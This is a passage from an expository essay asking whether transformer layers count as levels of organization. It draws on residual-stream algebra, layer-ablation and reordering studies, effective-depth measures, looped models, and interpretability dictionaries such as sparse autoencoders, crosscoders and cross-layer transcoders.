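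The state after layer 20 is a sum of 41 terms, one from the embedding and two from each of the 20 layers. If layers were levels, Oppenheim and Putnam's decomposition condition would require this state to consist entirely of things from layer 19, but only two of the terms come from that layer.

Grouping the terms differently doesn't restore the hierarchy. The state after layer 20 can be written as the state after layer 19 plus layer 20's two outputs, which makes the earlier state a part of the later one. But the two outputs are also parts, and they don't come from the next level down. The grouping is also arbitrary, since the state after layer 5 plus everything that layers 6 to 20 add gives the same vector.

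A sum also doesn't keep its terms separate. The number 12 could be 7 + 5 or 10 + 2, and you can't tell which by looking at it. A biologist can find the cells in an organism, but a researcher can't find the 41 terms in the vector, and has to record them during the run or run the model again. Some terms may also have cancelled out. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain neurons and attention heads clear space in the stream by writing the negative of what an earlier layer wrote. If layer 15 completely cancels the output of layer 3, that output is still a term in the equation, but none of it is left in the vector.

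The equation supports a hierarchy with two levels, outputs and sums of outputs. The states after layers 10 and 20 are both sums of outputs, so they are at the same level.

Skip connections also link layers that are far apart. Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrix one layer uses to write to the residual stream by the matrix a later layer uses to read from it. The product, which they call "virtual weights", describes how much of the earlier layer's output the later layer picks up. For layers 3 and 20, the product doesn't include the weights of layers 4 to 19. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for such direct links in Llama 3.1 70B by subtracting one layer's output from a later layer's input without changing the layers in between. Strong links were sparse, and some were between layers that were not close together.

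### Whether the stream is a mere aggregate

A heap of sand and an organism both have parts, but the heap is much less organized. In *Aggregativity* (1997), the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt calls a property of a whole emergent if it depends on how the parts are organized. He contrasts this with an aggregate, which is nothing more than the sum of its parts, and sets four conditions for it, which the web page *Wimsatt's Framework: Emergence as What Reduction Leaves Behind* summarizes. An aggregative property must survive exchanging parts for one another, making the whole larger or smaller, and taking the whole apart and putting it back together, and the parts' contributions must combine linearly. Mass meets all four conditions, and the heap weighs the same however its grains are arranged.

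A researcher who records the 41 vectors from one run can add them in any order or grouping and get the same total. Leaving one out changes the total by exactly that vector. The state is therefore an aggregate of the recorded outputs. Wimsatt treats aggregates as the limiting case in which organization is absent, so the relation between the state and these outputs is a poor match for the relation between an organism and its cells.

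However, the model normalizes the sum before passing it to the next sublayer. If one output has length 1 and the whole stream has length 10, that output has a tenth of the input's length after normalization. If later sublayers double the stream's length without changing this output, its share falls to a twentieth. The strength of one part of the stream in a later sublayer's input therefore depends on all the other parts.

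The components that read the residual stream are also nonlinear. If an MLP neuron activates only when its total input exceeds 1, two earlier outputs that contribute 0.6 each can activate it together but not separately. This violates the condition that contributions be linear. Exchanging layers also differs from exchanging their recorded output vectors, because a layer that runs at a different point gets a different input and produces a different output.

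The vector is therefore an aggregate of outputs, but by Wimsatt's standard the transformer is an organized system, because its behaviour depends partly on the order of its layers.

### Counting the paths through three sublayers

A skip connection gives information a choice of two routes at each sublayer, through it or around it. With three sublayers $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 routes from the input $y_0$ to the output $y_3$. If all three functions were linear, each route would be a separate term in the output, as multiplying out the brackets shows:

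$$y_3 = (1 + f_3)(1 + f_2)(1 + f_1)\,y_0$$

| Sublayers on the path | Paths | Number |
|---|---|---|
| None | The input goes straight to the output | 1 |
| One | $f_1$; $f_2$; $f_3$ | 3 |
| Two | $f_1$ then $f_2$; $f_1$ then $f_3$; $f_2$ then $f_3$ | 3 |
| Three | $f_1$ then $f_2$ then $f_3$ | 1 |

The sublayer $f_3$ is on four of these paths. It comes first on one of them, second on two and third on one. Its place in the network is fixed, but what reaches it may have already passed through two sublayers, one, or none, depending on the path. A model with 32 layers has 64 sublayers and $2^{64}$ paths, about 18 quintillion. A typical path passes through about half of the sublayers.

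Real sublayers are not linear, so this expansion is not exact. Without that assumption, the output is

$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_1) + f_3(y_2)$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the states after the first and second sublayers. This has four terms, not eight. To get eight, we would have to split $f_3(y_2)$ into what $f_3$ does to each piece of $y_2$ separately, and only a linear function allows that. Squaring, for example, turns 2 + 3 into 25, but squaring 2 and 3 separately and adding the results gives 13. The eight paths are real routes for information, but they are not eight separate contributions to the output.

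Elhage and colleagues obtain an exact expansion by simplifying the model. They study transformers without MLPs, set normalization aside, and "freeze" the attention patterns. This means running the model once to record how much weight each position gives to the others, then holding those weights fixed. The remaining computation is linear, but a different prompt would produce different attention patterns and so a different linear function. Treating the whole model as linear would be similar to the mistake Wimsatt warns against, which is concluding that a smooth curve is straight because a straight line can approximate it near one point.

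### Residual networks in 2016

The path view comes from research on images. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) contrasts it with the usual picture of vision, in which each stage of processing depends only on the output of the stage before. VGG, an older convolutional network without skip connections, works this way, but the skip connections in residual networks give each module a mixture of everything before it.

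Veit and colleagues removed single modules from trained networks and measured how well the networks then classified small photographs. Removing any one layer from a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. In a 110-layer residual network with 54 modules, removing one module made no noticeable difference, except for the few modules that shrink the image. The error rose smoothly as they removed more modules or swapped more random pairs. With ten modules removed, the error was still around 0.2, although only about a thousandth of the paths through the network were left (the paper gives a millionth, but $2^{44}$ is a thousandth of $2^{54}$).

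They concluded that the network behaves like an ensemble, a collection of many networks whose outputs are combined. More than 95 percent of the paths passed through only 19 to 35 of the 54 modules, and most of the training signal came through even shorter paths.

The smooth decline fits the ensemble view but doesn't establish it, because removing a few modules would also do limited harm if each made only a small correction to the running total. The contrast with VGG is more informative about levels. Swapping modules moved what Veit and colleagues call "high-level transformations" ahead of "low-level" ones, and the network still largely worked.

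### Removing, swapping and parallelizing transformer layers

Language models tolerate similar changes to their layers. Lad and colleagues took four GPT-2 and four Pythia models and either deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers, without retraining. Except when the change was at either end of the network, the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. For layers in the middle, swapping did less harm than deletion, so a layer still contributes something useful when it runs out of order.

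In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) went further and rearranged long stretches of Llama 2 7B (32 layers) and BERT-Large (24 layers). They kept the first and last few layers in place and changed all the layers between them. For Llama 2, they scaled the scores so that 0 was guessing and 1 was the intact model's performance, then compared the median across several benchmarks. The table ranks the changes to the middle layers by how quickly performance fell as they changed more layers.

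| Change to the middle layers | Rank (1 = most harmful) |
|---|---|
| Replacing them all with copies of the centre layer | 1 |
| Skipping them | 2 |
| Running them all on the same input and averaging the results | 3 |
| Running them in reverse order | 4 |
| Running them in random order | 5 |
| Running them in parallel three times, with each average as the next input | 6 |

The first row rules out the simplest explanation, that all the middle layers do the same thing. Replacing them with copies of one layer quickly reduced performance to the level of guessing. The middle layers seem to do different jobs on a shared kind of representation, and many of these jobs don't have to happen in a strict sequence. Sun and colleagues compare them to painters on an assembly line, where one paints wheels, another paints birds, and the picture suffers only somewhat if they change places.

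*Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) reports that running layers 17 to 27 of a 32-layer model in parallel reduced its depth to 23 steps and raised its perplexity by 3.1 points. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better.) Running layers 4 to 29 in neighbouring pairs, with the two layers in each pair in parallel, reduced the depth to 19 steps and raised perplexity by 2.9 points. Models of this size often have single-digit perplexity on ordinary text, so these increases are a real loss but not a collapse.

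In the paired version, layers 10 and 11 start from the same state, and neither receives the other's output. If depth were a level of organization, pairing them would have moved them to the same level without changing any of their weights. Rearranging a body could not put a cell and one of its molecules at the same level.

### What deeper models do with their additional layers

Csordás and colleagues tested whether models use later layers for harder problems and whether larger models add new levels at the top, as we might expect if depth were a hierarchy.

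They first measured how much each layer of Llama 3.1 70B changes the stream, by dividing the length of the layer's output by the length of the stream it enters. This ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model's 80 layers, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few. The ratio should decline somewhat as outputs add up in the stream, but that decline would be gradual and so doesn't explain the sharp drop. For example, if every output has length 1 and points in an unrelated direction, the stream has length 10 after 100 outputs, so the next output changes it by only a tenth.

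They then skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half changed those computations much less and had almost no effect on later tokens, though it still mattered for the token the model was about to predict. The second half seems to refine the current prediction in many fairly independent steps. Most of these results come from ten mathematics problems, so they may not hold for every kind of text.

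To test harder problems, Csordás and colleagues used mathematics problems of graded difficulty and questions that require several facts in succession, such as where the author of a certain book was born. A model that works out one fact before using it to find the next should need later layers for later steps. They computed a "depth score", the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens, using 20 examples at each level of difficulty. The score stayed flat as difficulty increased, so questions with more steps did not rely on later layers than questions with fewer steps did.

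Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B, and measured how well each map predicted the larger model's activations. Layers matched best when they had the same relative depth, so a layer halfway through the small model best predicted a layer about halfway through the large one. They conclude that the deeper model mostly spreads the same computation over more, smaller steps.

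Oppenheim and Putnam required a choice of levels that science could defend as natural. But if two models do similar work in different numbers of layers, the number of layers reflects how finely the designers divided the computation, a little like filming the same event at more frames per second. This is a problem for counting layers as levels. Still, a good linear match between the models doesn't rule out new computation in the larger one, since the linear maps are imperfect and may miss whatever is new.

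The same paper also contains evidence on the other side. Across 132 openly available base models, deeper ones generally performed better. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics, the models did use later layers for later steps of a calculation. A transformer can therefore learn to use depth in this way, even if the large pretrained models they examined show little sign of it.

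### Effective depth

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, tried to express how many distinct states a model passes through as one number. They ran 10,000 passages of text through each of sixteen decoder-only models and compared the states after every pair of layers with centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA is 1 if two layers arrange the passages identically, up to rotation and scale, and 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. If $s_{lm}$ is the similarity between the states after layers $l$ and $m$, and the model has $L$ layers, the effective depth works out as

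$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{m=1}^{L} s_{lm}}$$

This is 1 divided by the average similarity over all pairs of layers, including each layer with itself. It equals $L$ if all states are completely different and 1 if they are all the same.

The models with at least 7 billion parameters had between 32 and 64 layers, but their effective depths were only between 1.15 and 2.30. It would be easy to conclude that nearly all the layers are idle. Gahtan and colleagues explicitly warn against this, and the reason lies in the sum. Suppose that every layer adds an update of the same size that has nothing in common with any other update. The states after layers 10 and 20 still share the first ten updates, and their similarity is 10/20. For any two layers $l < m$ it is $l/m$, and putting these values into the formula gives

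$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2L}{L+1}$$

For 32 layers this is 1.94, and it stays below 2 for any number of layers, even in a model where every layer does something entirely new.

The informative comparison is therefore with this reference value. Fifteen of the sixteen models fell below it, by roughly 20 to 44 percent. The exception, Gemma-3-12b, also fell below it once Gahtan and colleagues corrected for a few unusually large activations. They attribute most of the gap to updates that resemble one another. Models with random weights had similarly low ratios of effective depth to actual depth, and training changed the ratio by at most 0.018. Because the ratio is nearly the same for trained and untrained models, it is little evidence of what the layers compute and can't be used to count levels.

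The same reasoning weakens one of Sun and colleagues' arguments. They found that the states after different middle layers point in similar directions, and took this as evidence that these layers share a representation. But if every layer's update were the same size and in an unrelated direction, the states after layers 10 and 20 would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.71, because they share the first ten updates. Their experiments with rearranged layers are better evidence.

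### Where the order matters

The layers are still not interchangeable. In the models that Lad and colleagues studied, deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the model's performance and made its next-token predictions very uncertain. They regard this layer as an extension of the embedding, which converts tokens into a form that the rest of the network can use. In some models, swapping the last two layers was about as harmful.

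The order of the middle layers matters more for some tasks than for others. Sun and colleagues found that performance fell most steeply on grade-school mathematics problems and science exam questions, and less steeply on tests of common sense. When they ran the middle layers in parallel, performance declined gradually on every benchmark except the mathematics problems. They suggest that step-by-step reasoning needs its steps to happen in order.

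Some computations need more than one layer. Elhage and colleagues found that a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs can do little more than look up short patterns. If one of its heads makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in" and "mind" more likely after "keep … at". With two attention layers, the model can learn *induction heads*, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose "Anna Kowalski" appears in a text and "Anna" appears again later. A head in an earlier layer records at "Kowalski" that the preceding token was "Anna". At the second "Anna", a head in a later layer finds that record and copies "Kowalski" as the likely next token. The two heads can't do this in the same layer, because all the heads in a layer start from the same state.

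The order of the two heads is therefore essential, but only as an order of cause and effect. The first head can be in any earlier layer, not just the one immediately before, because the skip connections carry its output forward.

### Models that run the same layers many times

Some transformers reuse a set of layers instead of giving every step its own weights. According to the short history in *Looped World Models* (2026), the Universal Transformer introduced the idea in 2019, and Ouro applied it in 2025 to language models with a full modern training process. If a model runs its whole stack of $L$ layers $T$ times, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives its effective depth as $L \times T$. (This counts computation steps and is unrelated to Gahtan and colleagues' measure.)

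Huginn, another model from 2025, loops only its middle layers. *LoopCD* (2026) describes it as having two layers at the start, four that run 32 times, and two at the end. It has the weights of 8 layers but performs 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 steps. The first looped layer runs at steps 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 127.

Huginn applies the same layer at 32 different steps, so if depth were a level of organization, that layer would be at 32 levels and would be higher than itself. Oppenheim and Putnam let a thing belong to several levels, but only if it decomposes into things from the lower ones. Huginn's layer at step 127 doesn't decompose into the same layer at step 3.

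A defender could rank the 32 *runs* of the layer instead of the layer itself, which is reasonable because Craver's levels also rank activities. But this gives up the idea that a layer, as a component, has a level. The runs are also related to each other in the same way as the layers of an ordinary transformer, with each one finishing before the next begins.

Whether to count such a model as deep or shallow depends on the question. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) uses an average linear map to estimate how a change at one point in the network affects a later point. In Huginn, the map for one pass through the loop was almost identical to the map for another, which fits the description of the model as "one programme run repeatedly". But a layer's effect on the final answer depended more on when it ran than on which weights it used, so in that respect Huginn resembles an ordinary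 deep network.

Looping works here because the developers trained the model for it. When Sun and colleagues repeated the centre layer of an ordinary model, they got their worst result.

### Designs that change the residual connection

In some recent models, sublayers no longer add their outputs to a single stream with equal weight. This changes the equation for the state, but a later state still isn't made up of parts from the layer just before it.

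*Hyper-connections* replace the single stream with several parallel ones. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *mHC*, introduced a more stable version, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model that uses a modified form with four streams. If $X_l$ is a matrix with one row per stream, *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) gives the update as

$$X_{l+1} = H_{\text{res}} X_l + H_{\text{post}}^{\top} F_l\left(H_{\text{pre}} X_l\right)$$

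Here $H_{\text{pre}}$ combines the streams into one input for the layer $F_l$, $H_{\text{post}}$ distributes the layer's output among the streams, and $H_{\text{res}}$ mixes the streams with one another. The entries of $H_{\text{res}}$ are never negative, and every row and column sums to one. Because the columns sum to one, mixing doesn't change the total of the streams, which is still the initial total plus a weighted sum of all earlier outputs. The argument about parts still applies, but many interpretability methods don't, because they assume a single stream.

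*Attention Residuals*, a design from the Kimi Team, makes a larger change. Its purpose, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains, is to counter the dilution of each layer's share as the sum grows. Instead of a running total, each sublayer receives its own weighted average of earlier outputs. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to sublayer $l$ as

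$$\sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i$$

where $v_0$ is the embedding, $v_i$ is the output of sublayer $i$, and the weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ are positive and sum to one. The model computes these weights with a softmax, much as an attention head weighs positions in the text. A late sublayer can therefore draw mainly on the embedding and give almost no weight to its immediate neighbour. This is even further from a hierarchy in which each level consists of the one below, and there is no longer one shared state that every sublayer reads.

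Storing every output takes a lot of memory, so a version that uses less memory groups consecutive sublayers into blocks and keeps only the sum of each finished block. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with blocks of eight sublayers, or four layers. This design makes each block's sum a whole whose parts are the outputs of its eight sublayers. The third block's sum contains none of the second block's outputs, so the third block is later than the second but at the same level.

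## Features that span layers and features that share one

Researchers usually describe the state after a layer by its features, such as "this text is about Denmark", rather than by listing the outputs that add up to it. In a transformer, one feature often appears in many layers, and one layer can represent both a single city and cities in general. If layers were levels, each feature should belong to one layer, and the features in a layer should be about equally specific.

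### One direction at 21 layers

Suppose the MLP in layer 5 of a 32-layer model writes a direction that means "Denmark" to the residual stream, and nothing changes this direction until layer 26 erases it. The skip connections carry it forward, so it is present in the 21 states after layers 5 through 25. A researcher who studies each layer separately will find a Denmark feature 21 times, while one who studies all the layers together may recognize a single feature.

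Both counts are correct, because the feature can be read from 21 states but the model computed it once. Counting it separately in each state makes the computation look more complicated than it is. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a hypothetical case. Two features are present through five successive layers, and the model combines them into a third, which is present in the last three of those layers. Studying each layer separately gives 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, with many arrows between them that only record that a feature is still there. An ideal joint description has three features.

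### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for finding features in one layer is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that researchers train on a model's activations. It takes an activation vector $x$, describes it with a list of feature activations $f$, and tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

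The list has many more entries than $x$ has dimensions. Each entry has its own column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the direction of that feature. People call the whole set of directions a dictionary. A common form of training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i} \rVert$$

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalizes strong and numerous activations, so the SAE has to reconstruct each vector from few features. These features often correspond to something a person can recognize. Other versions drop the second term and keep only the *k* strongest features for each vector.

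Training an SAE on layer 6 uses no information about layer 5. In the Denmark example, 21 SAEs would each use an entry for the same direction, and nothing would mark these entries as copies.

### Crosscoders

A *crosscoder* uses one list of features for several layers. For each token, it reads the activations $a^l$ at every layer $l$, multiplies each by a separate encoder matrix, and adds up the results. It then reconstructs every layer from the same list:

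$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_l W^l_{\text{enc}}\,a^l + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{a}^l = W^l_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^l_{\text{dec}}$$

A feature has one activation per token but a separate vector for each layer. The length of that vector shows how strongly the feature is present at that layer.

The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all layers and a penalty of

$$\sum_i f_i \sum_l \lVert W^l_{\text{dec},i} \rVert$$

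If the Denmark feature has a vector of length 1 at each of 21 layers, its penalty is 21 times its activation. The total penalty for 21 separate SAE features would be the same, so merging them into one crosscoder feature doesn't reduce the penalty, but it frees 20 dictionary entries.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss, which suggests that many of the features in separate SAEs repeat one another. The crosscoder used computing power less efficiently, by a factor of about two at large budgets.

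Most of the crosscoder's features were strongest at one layer and weaker before and after it. Some faded suddenly, but many faded gradually and stayed fairly strong in most or even all layers. For many features, then, the peak layer is only one of many where the feature is present.

A feature that builds up gradually may come from *cross-layer superposition*, in which several layers compute it together. Neighbouring layers add to the same stream, so they can work almost in parallel. For example, layer 5 could write 60 percent of the Denmark direction and layer 6 the other 40 percent. Lindsey and colleagues consider this natural when a model has more layers than a computation has steps. Alternatively, layer 5 could compute the whole feature and layer 6 could amplify it. The crosscoder's vectors are not enough to tell these cases apart.

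### Matching features between layers

Real features often change direction between layers, whereas the Denmark example assumes a fixed direction. In the crosscoder, feature directions were much more stable than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even where the feature remained strong. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the skip connections do not simply relay these features. The MLPs seem to pass on many of them in a different direction.

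Whether layers 5 and 25 contain "the same" feature then depends on the definition. An earlier method by Yun and colleagues matches features by their direction, while a crosscoder matches them by the data on which they are active. The two definitions can give opposite answers. Suppose that the Denmark direction turns by 4.5 degrees at every layer, always the same way. Neighbouring layers then have a cosine similarity of 0.997, so matching features layer by layer will link all 21 layers. But over 20 steps the direction turns by 90 degrees, so the similarity between layers 5 and 25 is zero.

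Researchers can also train a separate SAE for each layer and match the features afterwards, for example by clustering those that are active on similar texts. Lindsey and colleagues expect this to be difficult because SAE training is partly random. If a feature at layer 5 has no match at layer 6, the two SAEs may just have divided the same content differently.

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, avoided the matching problem by training one SAE on the activations from every layer, with each layer's vector as a separate example. Each feature has the same direction at every layer, but its activation can differ between layers. For a given token, a feature was often active at only one layer, and that layer differed from token to token. The researchers had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on.

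They measured this by working out how a feature's total activation for a token divides among the layers. If $h_j(x_{t,l})$ is the activation of feature $j$ for token $t$ at layer $l$, the share of layer $l$ is

$$P(l \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,l})}{\sum_{l'} h_j(x_{t,l'})}$$

The variance of this distribution is zero if the feature is active at a single layer. It would be about 37 for the Denmark direction, which is equally strong from layer 5 to layer 25. A feature that is active only at layer 4 for one token and only at layer 10 for another, with the same strength, has a variance of zero for each token but 9 for the two together. Lawson and colleagues found this sort of pattern on a large scale, with a variance about a hundred times greater across tokens than for single tokens.

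This makes it hard to assign each feature to a layer, since the right layer would depend on the token. It is weaker evidence against persistence than it seems, because in Lawson and colleagues' main experiments the SAE kept only the 32 strongest features for each vector, so a feature could drop off the list while its direction was still in the stream. A feature would also switch off if its direction drifted between layers, because the dictionary has only one direction for it. They tried to correct for drift with the tuned lens, a learned map from each layer's representation to that of the last layer, and got similar results. In larger models, features were more often active at several layers, though the largest model they tested had only about 3 billion parameters.

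### Cross-layer transcoders

SAEs and crosscoders describe what a state contains. To describe how a layer computes something, researchers use a *transcoder*, which predicts an MLP's output from its input through a sparse list of features. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

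Transcoders count persistent features differently from SAEs. If the Denmark direction stays in the stream after layer 5 and later MLPs add nothing to it, only layer 5's transcoder needs a feature that writes it. Copies appear when later MLPs write the direction again, which they often have a reason to do. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues note in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) that the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially in many models. Because of normalization, the model has to keep amplifying a feature to keep it readable.

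Their *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) combines this repeated writing into one feature. Each feature reads from the stream $x^l$ at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^l = \text{JumpReLU}(W^l_{\text{enc}}\,x^l), \qquad \hat{y}^l = \sum_{l' \le l} W^{l' \to l}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{l'}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, and $\hat{y}^l$ is the predicted output of the MLP in layer $l$. Training minimizes the sum of the prediction errors and a sparsity penalty over all layers. Replacing the MLPs with these predictions while leaving attention unchanged gives a *replacement model* whose features researchers can trace.

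| Dictionary | What it reads | What it predicts | How often it counts the Denmark feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE per layer | The state at that layer | The same state | 21 times |
| Multi-layer SAE | The state at any one layer | The same state | Once, if the direction doesn't drift |
| Crosscoder | The states at all layers | All of these states | Once |
| One transcoder per layer | The input of that layer's MLP | The output of the same MLP | Once for each MLP that writes it |
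| CLT | The stream at one layer | The MLP outputs from that layer on | Once |

The last column describes an ideal case, since a trained dictionary can miss a feature or divide it into several.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the two kinds of transcoder on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark". The per-layer transcoders showed a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The CLT replaced them all with features in layer 1. The average path from the input tokens to the answer had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders. As with the crosscoder, CLT features differed widely in how far they reached. Some wrote mainly to one or a few layers, others wrote strongly to every layer through the last, and most were in between.

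### How a sparsity penalty can remove a step

Seven Copenhagen features in a row are probably just repetition, but a CLT can also merge steps that are distinct. On the same prompt, the per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforcing each other. The CLT's graph does not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the interaction also happens in the original model, the CLT misrepresents how the model works.

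Suppose a model infers Denmark from Copenhagen in layer 5 and the Danish currency, the krone, from Denmark in layer 12. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) could learn a Copenhagen feature that writes "Denmark" at layer 5 and a Denmark feature that writes "krone" at layer 12. Or it could learn one Copenhagen feature that writes both. The two versions would make the same predictions on ordinary texts about Copenhagen.

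The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues use

$$\lambda \sum_l \sum_i \tanh\left(c\,\lVert W^l_{\text{dec},i} \rVert\,a^l_i\right)$$

where the norm is the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end as one long vector. Say that each decoder vector in the example has length 1, and that $c$ times the activation is 2. Two separate features cost 2 × tanh(2) ≈ 1.93. One feature that writes both vectors has a joint length of √2 and costs tanh(2.83) ≈ 0.99. Once the Copenhagen feature is active, letting it write "krone" as well costs only about 0.03.

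The shortcut works only for inputs that have their own features, so a Danish village too rare to have one would still need the Denmark feature. If a researcher replaces "Denmark" with "France" after layer 5, the original model should go on to "euro", while the shortcut still produces "krone".

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates the problem in a small model that computes a Boolean function in known steps. Cross-layer transcoders could produce the right outputs while replacing the model's multi-step computation with a sum of single steps, and widely used sparsity penalties encouraged this. The paper also reports preliminary evidence from real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes gave sharply different accounts of the same behaviour. Nobody knows the true steps in those models, so the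 disagreement alone doesn't show which account is wrong.

Sparsity can produce a false mechanism even within one layer. In Olah (2025), *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, the original model computes the absolute value of each input number with two neurons:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on varied inputs learned almost exactly these two functions for each number. Olah then made one input, with ones in the first three positions and zeros elsewhere, appear in 5 percent of the training data. The transcoder learned a special feature for that input, because one active feature is sparser than three, even though the original model does not treat the input differently. Olah largely removed this false feature by also training the transcoder to match how the model's output responds to small changes in its input. He describes all of these results as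 preliminary.

He also distinguishes SAEs from transcoders. An SAE only has to describe what the activations contain, so it can be hard to use but can't be wrong about mechanism. A transcoder is meant to show how the model gets from input to output. The evidence from crosscoders and multi-layer SAEs that features persist across layers therefore doesn't depend on whether CLTs find the right steps. But a crosscoder can also merge features that should be separate. If "Denmark" and "krone" were always active on the same texts, it could represent them as one feature whose direction changes between layers.

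### How closely replacement models match the original

Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active for a typical token. Its reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent. When they ran it in place of the MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's for half of the test prompts. They had left out prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80 percent confidence, so the test is harder than ordinary text. A CLT with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent.

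To study one prompt, they add the missing parts back as fixed corrections, which make the outputs agree exactly. Because the corrections force this agreement, it is no evidence about the mechanism, so they also changed features and compared the effects. On 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the replacement model had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature in the original model. In another test, they made the same change in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably in later layers. So a claim that one feature acts from layer 5 to layer 25 is much less secure than a claim about layers 5 and 6.

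Per-layer transcoders are not clearly better than the CLT. Their effects matched the original model's in direction about as well as the CLT's did. Their squared error was lower after one layer, but errors built up slightly faster in the largest per-layer transcoders.

More recent CLTs also leave a good deal unexplained. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained several kinds on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. Its own method ranks the features from all layers together for each token and keeps the strongest 360. This left 27.1 percent of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 27.6 percent when each layer kept ten features, and 32.2 percent for a JumpReLU version with more active features. With ten features per layer, more than 40 percent was unexplained in layers 15 to 19. Other studies found the most abstract content in these middle layers, so CLTs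 seem to be least accurate in the layers of most interest to anyone looking for a hierarchy of abstraction.

The same experiment shows that the layer under which a CLT lists a feature depends partly on the training method. In this design, a feature counts once toward the budget, however many layers it writes to. Layer 3 received 13.8 active features per token, although early layers are easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues relate this to an early feature's ability to write to all later layers with little added penalty. Many features still appeared further into the network, with 12 to 14 active in most of layers 10 to 22 and a peak at layer 16.

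### Five features in two dimensions

These dictionaries need so many entries because a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. This is *superposition*, and Elhage and colleagues explained it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) with a very small network. The network has to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them:

$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top} W x + b)$$

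Here $x$ contains the strengths of the five features, and each of the five columns of $W$ is one feature's direction in a plane. When the features were often active together, the network represented only two of them, at right angles to each other. When they were rare enough, it represented all five, with their directions 72 degrees apart like the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions then overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and directions two corners apart overlap by cos 144° ≈ −0.81. Suppose the directions have length 1 and only feature 1 is active, with strength 1. The network's readings are 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, and −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a bias of −0.31 removes the false readings for the neighbours. The bias also lowers the reading for feature 1 to 0.69, but slightly longer directions bring it back to 1, which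 makes the recovery exact.

The network gives the wrong output if features 1 and 3 are active together. Each has a value of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the bias removes, so the network misses both. Feature 2, which lies between them, has a value of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. Half of that remains after the bias is applied, so feature 2 appears active even though it is not.

Superposition is worthwhile only if features are rarely active together. If each feature is independently active 10 percent of the time, only one feature is active in 80 percent of the cases where any are. If each is active half of the time, the figure is 16 percent. Language models have thousands of dimensions instead of two, so their features can be much closer to perpendicular to each other.

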